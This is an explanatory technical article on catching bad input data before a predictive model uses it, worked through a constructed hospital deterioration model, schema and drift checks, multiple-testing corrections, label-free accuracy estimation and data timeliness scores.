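# Detecting bad input data before a predictive model acts on it: checks, data-quality scores and warnings

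## How bad inputs reach a prediction, and where they can be caught

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, a pump will fail or a patient will get worse. Its developers fit it to training data, which are past cases with recorded outcomes, and then use it on new cases. The data for new cases, such as sensor readings, hurriedly typed entries or files transferred between databases, usually reach the model without anyone looking them over first. An input check is any test that a system applies to those data before or alongside the prediction. Among the branches of research on such checks, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, distinguish data validation, which looks for broken data such as missing values; drift detection, which looks for changes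 in the overall pattern of incoming data; and out-of-distribution detection, which looks for single inputs far from anything in the training data.

Machine-learning systems need separate input checks because they "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). By contrast, a conventional program that receives text where it expects a number will often stop with an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents, no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample is small and includes failures unrelated to inputs, so it does not show what share of bad inputs goes unnoticed.

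### A hospital model and six faults

Here is a constructed example, small enough to work through by hand. A hospital ward uses a model to estimate the probability that a patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It has three inputs: heart rate in beats per minute, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) in mmHg, and blood lactate, a substance that tends to rise in severe illness, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The model first adds up a risk total, *z*, and then converts it into a probability, *p*:

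*z* = −4 + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) − 0.03 × (pressure − 120) + 0.4 × (lactate − 1)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights are invented. The ward pages a doctor when *p* reaches 50%. At 8:00 a patient has a heart rate of 80, a blood pressure of 120 and a lactate of 2.0, which gives *z* = −3.6 and a probability of 3%. By 18:00 the patient has a heart rate of 130, a blood pressure of 90 and a lactate of 6.0, which gives *z* = 0.4 and a probability of 60%, so the ward pages a doctor.

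Real systems are larger but work the same way. eCARTv5 predicts the same outcome from 97 inputs. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model on almost two million hospital admissions.

| Fault | What is true | What the model receives | Probability from the true values | Probability returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
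| Wrong unit | 8:00, lactate 2.0 mmol/L, which is 18 mg/dL | lactate 18 | 3% | 94% |
| Stuck sensor | 18:00, heart rate 130 | heart rate 80 | 60% | 25% |
| Old laboratory result | 18:00, lactate 6.0 | the 8:00 lactate, 2.0 | 60% | 23% |
| Missing value replaced by a default | 18:00, lactate 6.0, but nobody took a sample | a "normal" lactate, 1.0 | 60% | 17% |
| Patient unlike those in training | a healthy infant: heart rate 140, pressure 85, lactate 1.5 | the same values | 28%, which means nothing for an infant | 28% |
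| Falsified reading | 18:00, pressure 90 | an invented pressure, 120 | 60% | 38% |

The wrong unit causes a false page, while the stuck sensor, the old result, the default value and the falsified reading each prevent a page that the patient needed.

Laboratories report lactate in mmol/L or in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and *Lactate, an Essential Metabolic Marker* converts mg/dL to mmol/L by multiplying by 0.11. A lactate of 18 mmol/L would be alarming but possible. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock* accepted values up to 50 mmol/L as plausible and found maxima of 27.0 and 26.0 in two intensive-care databases, so a limit at 50 would not catch 18 mg/dL misread as 18 mmol/L. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites earlier work in which missing or inconsistent units affected as much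 as 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

Stuck sensors are just as hard to spot from a single reading, because the value they repeat can be a normal one, such as a heart rate of 80. *Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart-home sensors, defines a stuck-at fault as a run of readings that stays constant for longer than expected, even if the value is within the normal range.

eCARTv5 carries the most recent value of an input forward when there is no new one. Churpek's team made an exception for lactate because it changes quickly, so the system treats it as missing after 24 hours. That rule is sensible, but it would not catch the old lactate in the example, which is ten hours old.

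Defaults come in several forms. In the clinic records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, a laboratory value of 0 meant that no result was available. The pulse oximeter in *Lightweight physiologic sensor performance during pre-hospital care delivered by ambulance clinicians* stored a heart rate of 255 both when it came off the finger and when it was attached but working in poor conditions. The value appeared in 12 of 16 heart-rate traces. A default lactate of 1.0 is harder to spot than a heart rate of 255 because it looks like a healthy result. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* that this effect can falsely reassure staff at the bedside, because the score may come out low when much of a patient's data is missing.

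Falsified readings can come from staff as well as hackers. A staff member who enters a pressure that nobody measured can put the same number in the record as an intruder who alters it.

### Why the output looks normal

The final step of the calculation, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), returns a number between 0 and 1 for every *z*, so even a nonsensical input produces a valid-looking risk. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a deterioration model in daily use at a Toronto hospital, whose training data included systolic pressures as high as 16,070. If that value is entered into the constructed model at 8:00, *z* drops to about −482 and the screen shows a risk of 0%, the lowest on the ward.

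Other kinds of model share this property. A decision tree sends every number down one branch or another, so 16,070 lands in the same group as the highest real pressures. A neural-network classifier usually ends by rescaling its outputs into positive numbers that add up to one.

The prediction also doesn't show whether the inputs were correct. The 25% that the model returns with the stuck sensor may be a good estimate for patients with a heart rate of 80, a pressure of 90 and a lactate of 6.0, but this patient is not one of them. The model returns the same 25% for many patients whose data are correct.

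A large batch of outputs can reveal more than a single output. In image experiments by Rabanser and his co-authors, the best method for detecting a changed data source compared a classifier's outputs on new images with its outputs on familiar ones. This comparison works on whole batches and cannot show whether any one input is unlike the training data, so a doctor deciding about one patient needs a different check.

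### Classes of bad input

Five terms cover the faults in the table.

- A *corrupted* input differs from what was true, or from what the instrument measured, because of a fault in sensing, entry, transfer or conversion.
- A *stale* input was correct when someone recorded it but may no longer describe the present.
- A *missing* input is a field that the model expects and for which there is no value.
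- An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is unlike the training data, whether or not it is accurate.
- A *manipulated* input is one that somebody has changed or made up on purpose.

An input can belong to more than one class, because the classes depend on different things: whether the value is wrong, whether it is out of date, whether it differs from the training data, and whether someone altered it deliberately. The infant's readings are accurate but OOD, while the frozen heart rate of 80 is wrong but looks ordinary. A pressure of 16,070 is both corrupted and OOD, so it is easy to catch. A check may flag a true lactate of 26 because it is so rare, yet the patient who has it is in grave danger. Some values cannot be classified on their own, such as a heart rate of 0, which may mean that the heart has stopped or that the sensor has come off.

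The same pattern appears in medical imaging, where *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) lists three sources of trouble for a classifier: damaged images, disease variants that were absent from training, and new clinics with different scanners. The model may misclassify an image from a new scanner even if the image is sharp and accurate.

For a model trained on adult patients, one infant's data are an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A month in which children fill a tenth of the ward's beds is a distribution shift, a change in the overall pattern of incoming data compared with the training data. Neither has to cause harm. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) note in their review of 27 studies, *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, that an OOD input does not necessarily cause a safety violation.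 Rabanser's group observe that real data shift all the time, often harmlessly.

### Bad inputs, bad models and dirty training data

A wrong prediction does not prove that the input was bad. The simplest way to tell is to correct the input and run the model again. With the true heart rate of 130, the constructed model returns 60%, which shows that the fault lay in the data. The infant's inputs contain no error to correct. A model can also go wrong on error-free, familiar inputs if the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, for example because a new treatment saves most patients with high lactate. Input checks cannot detect this change because the inputs look the same as before.

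Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, ran the correct-and-rerun test on a whole hospital. Their model estimated the risk of a gut infection caught during a hospital stay. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. On 2019–20 records from a research database it reached 0.778. Live in 2020–21, on data that the hospital's systems supplied within hours, it reached 0.767. The team then waited, pulled the same 2020–21 patients out of the research database, and scored them again: 0.783. The loss splits into two parts:

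0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The route by which the data arrived made the model slightly worse at ranking patients, though the drop in AUROC was not statistically significant. The change of year did not hurt the ranking, but it affected the accuracy of the predicted probabilities more than the route did. Engineers call a difference between how a system computes an input in training and in use *training-serving skew*. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two routes at least once, though only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases.

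Some errors were much larger than the average. For 46 of the 26,864 hospital stays, the highest live score and the highest score from the research database differed by more than 0.5. In 41 of those 46 stays, the live data pipeline had failed on many of the patient's days in hospital.

Some problems are hard to classify as either bad input or a bad model. While Pou-Prom and colleagues were testing CHARTwatch, their hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The new results were accurate and the model had not changed, but the numbers no longer meant what they had in the training data, so the team rescaled them.

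Checking live inputs also differs from cleaning training data, even where the rules look alike. Someone cleaning a data set has all the records at once and time to study them. In the thyroid study, the pattern of glucose values suggested mmol/L with a lost decimal point, so a recorded 45 was read as 4.5 mmol/L and converted to a healthy 81 mg/dL. On a ward, a single 45 may be a true reading in mg/dL, from a patient who needs sugar immediately. A researcher can also delete a doubtful row, but a patient with a doubtful reading still needs care.

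### Check, score, decision, wording

Between a suspect value and the sentence that a doctor reads there are four steps. The table follows the ten-hour-old lactate through them.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | The old lactate at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | input values with their units, times and sources, plus something to compare them with | one result for each check | "lactate is ten hours old"; heart rate and pressure pass |
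| Score | the results of all the checks | a data-quality score: a number or grade | "poor" for lactate, "good" for the rest |
| Decision | the score, the model's output and what is at stake | the usual answer, an answer with a warning, a fallback (a simpler or more cautious method), or no answer | fall back on heart rate and pressure alone |
| Wording | the decision and the reasons for it | the message to the user | "Lactate out of date. Heart rate and pressure abnormal. Repeat the lactate." |

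Data can be checked at the sensor or entry form, on arrival in a database, in the code that prepares the inputs, or inside the model. Earlier checks have more information to use. By the time a lactate result reaches the formula above, it is only the number 18, and the unit and the hour of the blood sample may be lost. COMPOSER, the sepsis model of Shashikumar and colleagues, checks late, within the same component that makes the decision. It compares its internal summary of a patient with stored examples from development and labels the case "indeterminate" if the match is too poor.

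A check's *detection rate* is the share of bad inputs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good inputs it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lactate results are bad, and a check flags 15 of those and 49 of the 980 good ones. Its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Yet 49 of the 64 flags, about three in four, fall on good data because good data are so much more common, and someone has to spend time on each of those false alarms. Medical papers also use "false alarm" for an alert about a patient who turns out to be well. A data check can reduce the number of those alerts while producing more false alarms of its own.

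Many checks also depend on *reference data*, the data that define what is normal. CHARTwatch's training records show why the choice of reference matters. Their highest body temperature was 6,932 °C, but 99% of the values were at or below 38.3 °C. An upper limit set at the maximum would let nearly every error through, while a limit of 38.3 °C would stop the errors but also reject a real fever of 39.5 °C. Gopinath and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a fault from before training becomes part of the reference data and a check that relies on that data misses the same fault later. They combined separate studies to describe this pattern, none of which followed it from start to finish.

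Designers can easily overlook the wording of alerts. When a data extraction failed, CHARTwatch could use an earlier extract up to three hours old. The alert text its developers published includes the patient's name and record number, a warning of a high risk of intensive care or death, and a link to the clinical protocol, but no field for the age of the data.

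## Checking a data feed against rules and against its own past

Most teams that check incoming data start with a *schema*, a written list of what each record must contain. A program can check each record against this list before it reaches the model. But a schema covers only the faults its writers foresaw, so many teams also compare each new batch with earlier ones and investigate when they differ.

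### What a schema contains

A schema for the constructed hospital model could contain five kinds of rule. The program applies them in the order shown in the table, because it must find the lactate field and confirm that it holds a number before it can check whether the value is within limits.

| Rule | For the hospital feed | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fields | heart rate, both blood pressures, lactate, lactate unit, sample time, arrival time | a software update renames the lactate field |
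| Types | lactate is a number | the laboratory sends the word "clotted" |
| Ranges | systolic pressure from 30 to 300 mmHg, lactate from 0 to 50 mmol/L | a pressure of 16,070 |
| Allowed values | the lactate unit is "mmol/L" | the unit is "mg/dL" |
| Relations between fields | the lower blood pressure is below the systolic one | somebody has swapped the two columns |

The lactate of 18 mg/dL passes the range rule, but the units rule catches it if the feed includes the unit. The frozen heart rate of 80 passes every rule in the table.

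Some relations matter to only one model. *A Unified AI System for Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (Saini, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the asset manager BlackRock that checks data on arrival for the whole company and again for each model. After the company-wide checks, a pricing model might also require the average gap between corporate and government bond yields to stay within its usual range. A severe breach stops the process, while a lesser one only triggers a notification.

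Rules can also apply to a batch as a whole. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives the example of a rule that at least 99% of the values in one column must be present wherever another column exceeds ten. Such a rule suits a nightly data load but gives weak protection to a single prediction. A batch of 1,000 hospital records would pass a 99% rule with ten lactate values missing, and one of those might belong to the patient whose risk the model is about to estimate.

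### How software infers the rules, and who approves them

Few teams want to write rules by hand for a table with hundreds of columns. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes an Amazon system, now an open-source library called Deequ, that proposes rules automatically. It makes three passes over a sample of the data. The first counts the records and, for each column, works out the type, counts how many values are present and estimates how many are distinct. The second computes the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the numeric columns. The third counts how often each value occurs in columns that have few distinct values. Deequ then uses rules of thumb to turn these figures into constraints. If a column has no missing values in the sample, it proposes that the column must never have any, and if a column has only a few distinct values,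 it proposes that no others be allowed.

Such guesses can be wrong, as Schelter's team found with records of 5,180 Twitter users. They inferred rules from a tenth of the records and applied them to the rest. The list of allowed languages fitted 99.1% of the remaining records but left out rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. Deequ also proposed the nonsensical rule that no two users could have posted the same number of messages. A second model, which uses column names, gave that rule a 2% chance of being right, so the system dropped it. The language rule was still useful, because investigating its failures revealed that one language appeared as both "en-gb" and "en-GB".

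Schelter's team leaves the final choice of rules to the user. Chen and colleagues note that engineers typically have to edit the rules that Deequ and Google's tool suggest. The schema in Google's tool lets a team mark a field as experimental, in production or deprecated, because missing data in an experimental field is less urgent.

Approving a change requires knowledge of both the subject and the software. When the hospital that uses CHARTwatch switched to a more sensitive troponin test, an engineer could have stopped a range rule from failing by widening the range. The model would then have received numbers on an unfamiliar scale without any alarm. In BlackRock's system, staff can change the limits without reinstalling the software. This speeds up repairs, but it also means a limit can change without the review that a change to the program would normally get.

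### What the deployments found

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) report in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that hundreds of product teams at Google used their system to check several petabytes of data a day. They say it caught errors early, improved models and saved engineers debugging time. When one team was moving to a new machine-learning platform, the checks showed that a large share of its training data had missing fields, which the team traced to a bug in the code that generated the data. Schelter's group report similar benefits at Amazon, where teams spent less time inspecting samples by eye and could stop publishing a data set if it looked abnormal. All these accounts come from the tools' builders, and those from Amazon include no count of the faults the checks caught or missed.

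Chen's team did count results, using 63 small test cases. Each case paired a piece of program code with a data sample that the code could process. A tool had to accept one new sample and reject another that broke an assumption hidden in the code. In the table, TFDV is TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source version of Google's system, and GPT-5 is a language model from OpenAI.

| Method | Bad samples flagged (of 63) | Good samples flagged (of 63) |
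|---|---|---|
| Deequ, suggested rules | 27 (43%) | 19 (30%) |
| TFDV, inferred schema | 32 (51%) | 31 (49%) |
| GPT-5, one request for rules | 57 (90%) | 33 (52%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 48 (76%) | 2 (3%) |

The schema that TFDV inferred flagged good samples almost as often as bad ones. But the comparison favours PrismaDV, because the same team built both the system and the benchmark, and the benchmark depends on assumptions in code that Deequ and TFDV do not read. The benchmark also tests the rules the software suggested before any engineer had edited them.

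### What has changed by 2026

The rules are much the same as they were in 2018, but language models now write some of them. PrismaDV summarises the data, then uses a language model to find which columns a program reads, what the program assumes about them, and which constraints would test those assumptions. In a fictitious example from Chen's team, a program emails every customer whose booking is complete, so each completed booking needs an email address. Deequ misses this rule because it analyses one column at a time. Akella and Narayanam (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation*, filter the sample by clustering, then also use language models to write the rules and the code that applies them.

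*Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents a version of PrismaDV that shows each assumption with references to the lines of code behind it, so an engineer can judge the rule before using it. The system discards any rule that fails on the sample data. This removes many mistakes, but if the sample already contains completed bookings without an email address, the system also discards the correct rule that requires one.

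Limits have also become less rigid. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service built on Deequ that can set limits based on earlier runs. One example rule in its documentation requires more rows than the average of the last ten runs. A stable feed would fail that rule about half the time, so a team would set the limit lower, such as at 80% of the average. A feed that lost 1% of its rows every day would still pass each day, even though half of its rows would be gone after 69 days.

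The same service can forecast a statistic, such as the number of rows, and flag values that depart from the forecast, so no fixed limit is needed. AWS extended this feature to tables in its data catalogue in August 2026, according to its *Amazon Glue Data Quality now supports anomaly detection and writing results* (2026). Forecasts can also cause false alarms, and the service had extended straight-line trends too far when data arrived at irregular intervals. Three days after that announcement, AWS's *Amazon Glue Data Quality makes ETL anomaly detection free* (2026) introduced a mode that compares new values with a constant level instead.

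### Finding training-serving skew in the logs

Live data can satisfy the schema and still differ from the training data, because different programs often prepare the two. A Google team working on customer feedback found a text field that was in lower case in the live data but had capitals inside the words in the training data. Both versions were valid text, but the model treated them as different values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

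To find such differences, engineers have the live system log every input exactly as the model received it, along with the time and the case's identity. They later run the same cases through the training code and compare the two versions field by field. They must restrict the training code to data that existed when the prediction was made, or a laboratory's later correction will look like a programming error. Ötles and colleagues made this kind of matched comparison for their infection model.

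A method that takes less work compares only the distribution of the logged values with that of the training values, but it misses values attached to the wrong patients. If a bug attaches each patient's lactate to the next patient on the list, the distribution stays the same, while the matched comparison finds nearly every value wrong. Matching happens after the prediction, so it protects later patients but not the one whose data went wrong. Some teams avoid much of the problem by training the next model on the logged inputs.

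### Four ways to compare a new batch with an old one

Suppose the hospital keeps last year's records as reference data and compares each new week's records with them. It can choose among several tests, which differ in how many fields they examine at once and how they treat batch size.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* examines one numeric field. For every possible value, it computes the share of records at or below that value in the old batch and in the new one, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of last year's lactates were at or below 2.0 but only 55% of this week's are, the gap at that point is 0.15. For batches of *n* and *m* records, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

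1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

With 100 records in each batch, the limit is 0.19, so a largest gap of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The limit falls to 0.061 with 1,000 records per batch and to 0.002 with a million, at which point the test will flag differences far too small to matter.

The *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, works with categories. If *p* is a category's old share and *q* its new share, then

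PSI = sum over all categories of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

Imagine that half of the ward's patients used to come from the emergency department and half from planned surgery, and that the split is now 70/30:

(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large, so 0.17 is worth checking. But the index does not account for batch size. A batch with seven emergency patients out of ten also has a PSI of 0.17, yet if the true split is 50/50, 34% of batches of ten will be at least that uneven in either direction. The index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the batches, so analysts usually add a small number to each share.

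Testing fields one at a time can miss a change in how they go together. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) examines all fields at once with a function *k*, which is 1 for two identical records and falls towards 0 as they become less alike:

MMD² = average *k* within the old batch + average *k* within the new batch − 2 × average *k* between the batches

Suppose each patient record contains heart rate and blood pressure, with +1 for a high value and −1 for a low one. The old batch holds the patients (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and the new batch holds (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Each field has one high and one low value in both batches, so a KS test on each field gives a gap of zero. If the similarity between two records is *k* = e^(−*d*²/4), where *d* is the distance between them, the average similarity is 0.57 within each batch and 0.37 between batches, so MMD² is 0.40. To check whether a result from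 real batches could be due to chance, analysts randomly reassign the records to the two batches many times and count how often MMD² is at least as high as the original result.

MMD also needs careful setup. When Chen's group applied an MMD-based test to descriptive statistics of the samples in their 63 cases, the test flagged all 63 bad samples, but also all 63 good ones.

The last method trains a classifier to tell old records from new. Analysts label the old records 0 and the new ones 1, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If the batches are alike, it should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test records split evenly between old and new, guessing gives around 500 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 16, so 560 correct answers are strong evidence of a difference. Engineers can then start by examining the records that the classifier rates most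 likely to be new. They have to remove dates and record numbers before training, or the classifier will use those to tell the batches apart.

### Two hundred fields, every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A team that tests 200 fields every day can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. If the fields are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is about 0.004%.

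The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each field is then tested at the 0.025% level, and false alarms occur on at most one day in twenty. The tests also become less sensitive. With 1,000 records in each batch, the KS limit rises from 0.061 to 0.095, so moderate shifts that would have raised an alarm no longer do.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags. Analysts sort the *p*-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if nothing had changed, from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/200, the next with 0.05 × 2/200 and so on. They then flag the largest *p*-value that falls below its limit, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.004, and the rest are above their limits.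 The first five limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125, so the procedure flags the first four fields, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

Neither correction solves the problem of testing every day. A team that averages one false alarm every twenty days still gets about 18 a year. If it keeps adding new records to the same batch and retesting, an ordinary test will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

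*Sequential tests* allow constant checking. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the ward's 50/50 split, the test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for each emergency patient and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for each surgical one. While the split stays at 50/50, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the score doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the split is really 70/30, the score reaches 20 after roughly 40 patients. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 200 fields at or below 5%, the team raises the limit to 20 × 200 = 4,000, which the score reaches after roughly 100 patients at the same 70/30 split.

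This test is slow to detect changes that come late, because the score usually shrinks to almost nothing during a long normal period and then has to climb back. A related method, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The reset removes the lifetime guarantee, but with a limit of 10,000 the average wait for a false alarm is still at least 10,000 patients. A shift to 70/30 raises an alarm after a little over 100 patients.

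Many working systems use simpler limits. In an example from Schelter's team, Deequ issues a warning if a day's number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the earlier average, and an error if it is more than four. If 200 such statistics each followed a bell curve, the three-deviation rule would produce a false alarm about every other day. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, worked on this problem at a large technology company. Their method's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

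### Whether a shift harms the model

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton set the pattern for much later work on this subject with *Failing Loudly*. They altered images in known ways, reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, and compared old and new batches with several of these tests. Their best method compared a classifier's outputs, using a KS test on each output with a Bonferroni correction. They also detected a shift between the official training and test images of a standard collection of handwritten digits, apparently because of small differences in how people wrote the 6. The shift, though real, was practically harmless, since classifiers trained on the training images do very well on the test images.

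The ward's change from 50/50 to 70/30 gives a PSI of 0.17 whether it improves or worsens the model's accuracy. If the model is right for 90% of emergency patients and 80% of surgical ones, the change raises its overall accuracy from 85% to 87%. If those two rates are swapped, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83%.

A second benchmark from Chen's team shows how often data checks flag harmless errors. The team wrote 60 programs and ran each on 25 batches with deliberate errors, 1,500 runs in all. The errors made the program crash or broke one of its assumptions in 673 runs, and did neither in the other 827. Deequ's suggested rules flagged 83% of the harmful batches and 84% of the harmless ones. Since all the batches contained errors, Deequ was often right to flag them, but its flags did not indicate whether the errors would harm the program.

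The direct way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. On the ward the outcome is known after 24 hours, though a doctor who responds to a page may prevent the event the model predicted. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. As a shortcut, Rabanser's group proposed having experts label the new cases that look least like the old ones and checking the model on those.

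### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. Many methods use the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. In *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), analysts start with labelled cases. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000, they find the confidence level that exactly 900 cases exceed, say 0.8. They then count how many new cases exceed 0.8. If 780 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

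Another method, *agreement*, runs several models on the new cases and estimates their accuracy from how often they give the same answer. Both methods fail if the models make the same mistakes with high confidence.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, every method scored a group of models without using the labels. The team then ranked the models by score and by true accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The team called a method effective on a data set if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

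| Data set | What differs from training | Effective methods (of 10) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial damage to small images | 9 | 0.746 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds of photographs | 9 | 0.705 |
| ImageNet-C | severe artificial damage to photographs | 4 | 0.576 |
| iWildCam | wildlife cameras in new places | 0 | 0.328 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue images from other hospitals | 2 | 0.185 |
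| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women, a group on which models do badly | 1 | −0.248 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work for artificial damage but generally fail on natural shifts. The first claim is too generous, since by their own figures only four methods were effective on ImageNet-C and two on a smaller version of it. Agreement passed the 0.7 threshold on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any other method, and ATC did so on 19. But on CheXpert, agreement had a correlation of −0.530, so it tended to rate the worse models higher.

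Confident mistakes probably explain many of these failures. Consider models trained on the CelebA data set to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most blond people in the training images are women, so the models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then rate the model highly on the people it gets wrong. By contrast, Yu's team suggest that most methods do well on NICO++ because a new background changes the image much more than it changes the link between the image and the correct answer. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change in that link.

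These results are a weak guide for a hospital with a single model. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten percentage points would still get a perfect rank correlation, but it would badly mislead a hospital about its own model's accuracy. Of the 29 data sets, 27 contain images, two contain text and none contain tables of measurements like those on the ward.

### Plausible errors and single bad records

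A schema cannot catch a wrong value that its rules allow. Schelter's team give the example of a red product listed as blue, which passes because blue is an allowed colour. Deequ has one check that can help, which trains a small model to predict one column from others. On 845,000 fashion products, the model predicted the brand from the name and other text with an F1 score of 99.5%. F1 penalises both missed brands and wrong guesses. If that score dropped on new data, somebody might have mixed up the brands. The check only works where the other columns contain enough information to predict the column being checked, and it produces one score for the whole column, so a few wrong brands would hardly change the score.

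Batch tests can also miss individual false readings. In a batch of 1,000 records, changing one record moves the KS gap by at most 0.001, and with 1,000 reference records the test warns only when the gap exceeds 0.061. Sixty patients could therefore have false heart rates without triggering a warning if the batches otherwise matched. The frozen reading of 80, where the true rate was 130, lowers the week's average by only 0.05 beats per minute.

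## Missing values and data that are too old

A lactate result can pass every schema check and fit last year's distribution even if it is ten hours old. A "normal" lactate that a program inserted because nobody took a sample can pass the same checks. To catch both faults, a system needs a record of the time each value refers to and whether anyone measured it.

### Four times for one value

A record can have four different times, but many databases store only one or two. In the table, the link between the laboratory and the hypothetical ward fails in the morning, and the laboratory resends its results when the link is restored at 17:55.

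| Time | A lactate of 2.0 | A penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Event: when the fact was true | 8:00, a nurse draws the blood | 2009, the patient gets a rash |
| Measurement: when a person or device recorded it | 8:20, the analyser produces a result | 2015, a family doctor writes it down |
| Arrival: when it reached the system | 17:55, the link comes back | 9:00 today, the hospital imports the old records |
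| Last confirmation: when somebody checked that it still held | never | 9:30 today, a nurse asks the patient |

At 18:00, the lactate result is five minutes old by its arrival time but ten hours old by its event time, so a check that uses the arrival time will pass it. The allergy record dates from 2009 but is reliable because the nurse confirmed it this morning.

Software can also overwrite these times. Moving a database may stamp every record with the date of the move, and saving a form without changing anything may update its "last modified" date. Some of these errors are easy to find. A measurement time later than the arrival time means a clock is wrong, and thousands of records with the same time suggest a bulk transfer.

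A check that runs only when data arrive can't detect that data have stopped arriving, so engineers add a timer. If a heart monitor should send a reading every minute, the timer can raise a warning after three minutes without one.

### Turning age into a score

Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1998), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, proposed a formula that turns age into a score between 0 and 1:

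timeliness = max(0, 1 − age / shelf life)^*s*

The shelf life is how long a value remains usable, and *s* sets how much age lowers the score. A value that is 6 hours old with a shelf life of 24 hours scores 1 − 6/24 = 0.75 if *s* is 1, and 0.75² = 0.56 if *s* is 2. Once the value is 24 hours old, it scores 0 in both cases.

A value's age must include the time before it reached the system. *A Technique For Timeliness Measurement In Information Manufacturing System (IMS)* (Islam and Helfert, 2013) calculates age from how old the value was on entry, when it entered and when the system delivered it. The old lactate was 9 hours 55 minutes old on entry and the system delivered it 5 minutes later, so it scores 0.58 with a 24-hour shelf life and *s* = 1. A program that counted only the last 5 minutes would give it 0.997.

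The timeliness score also has to be recalculated at each use, because the same input data will have a different score tomorrow. *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems* separates timeliness from other aspects of data quality partly for this reason.

The formula needs a known shelf life, but the right figure may vary from case to case. A lactate measurement from a stable patient may remain useful for most of a day, while one from a patient in shock may be useless within an hour or two. Choosing *s* also takes judgement. The result is not a probability, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean the value has a 56% chance of being right.

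Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier (2007), in *How to Measure Data Quality*, list interpretability among the requirements for a good measure. Their approach defines how current a value is as the probability that it is still true. If values become outdated at a constant rate, that probability is

*P*(still true) = e^(−decay rate × age)

If customer addresses go out of date at a continuous rate of 20% a year, a three-year-old address has a probability of e^(−0.2 × 3) = 0.55 of still being correct. At this rate, about 18% of addresses are wrong after one year. If exactly 20% went wrong each year, the probability after three years would be 0.8³ = 0.51.

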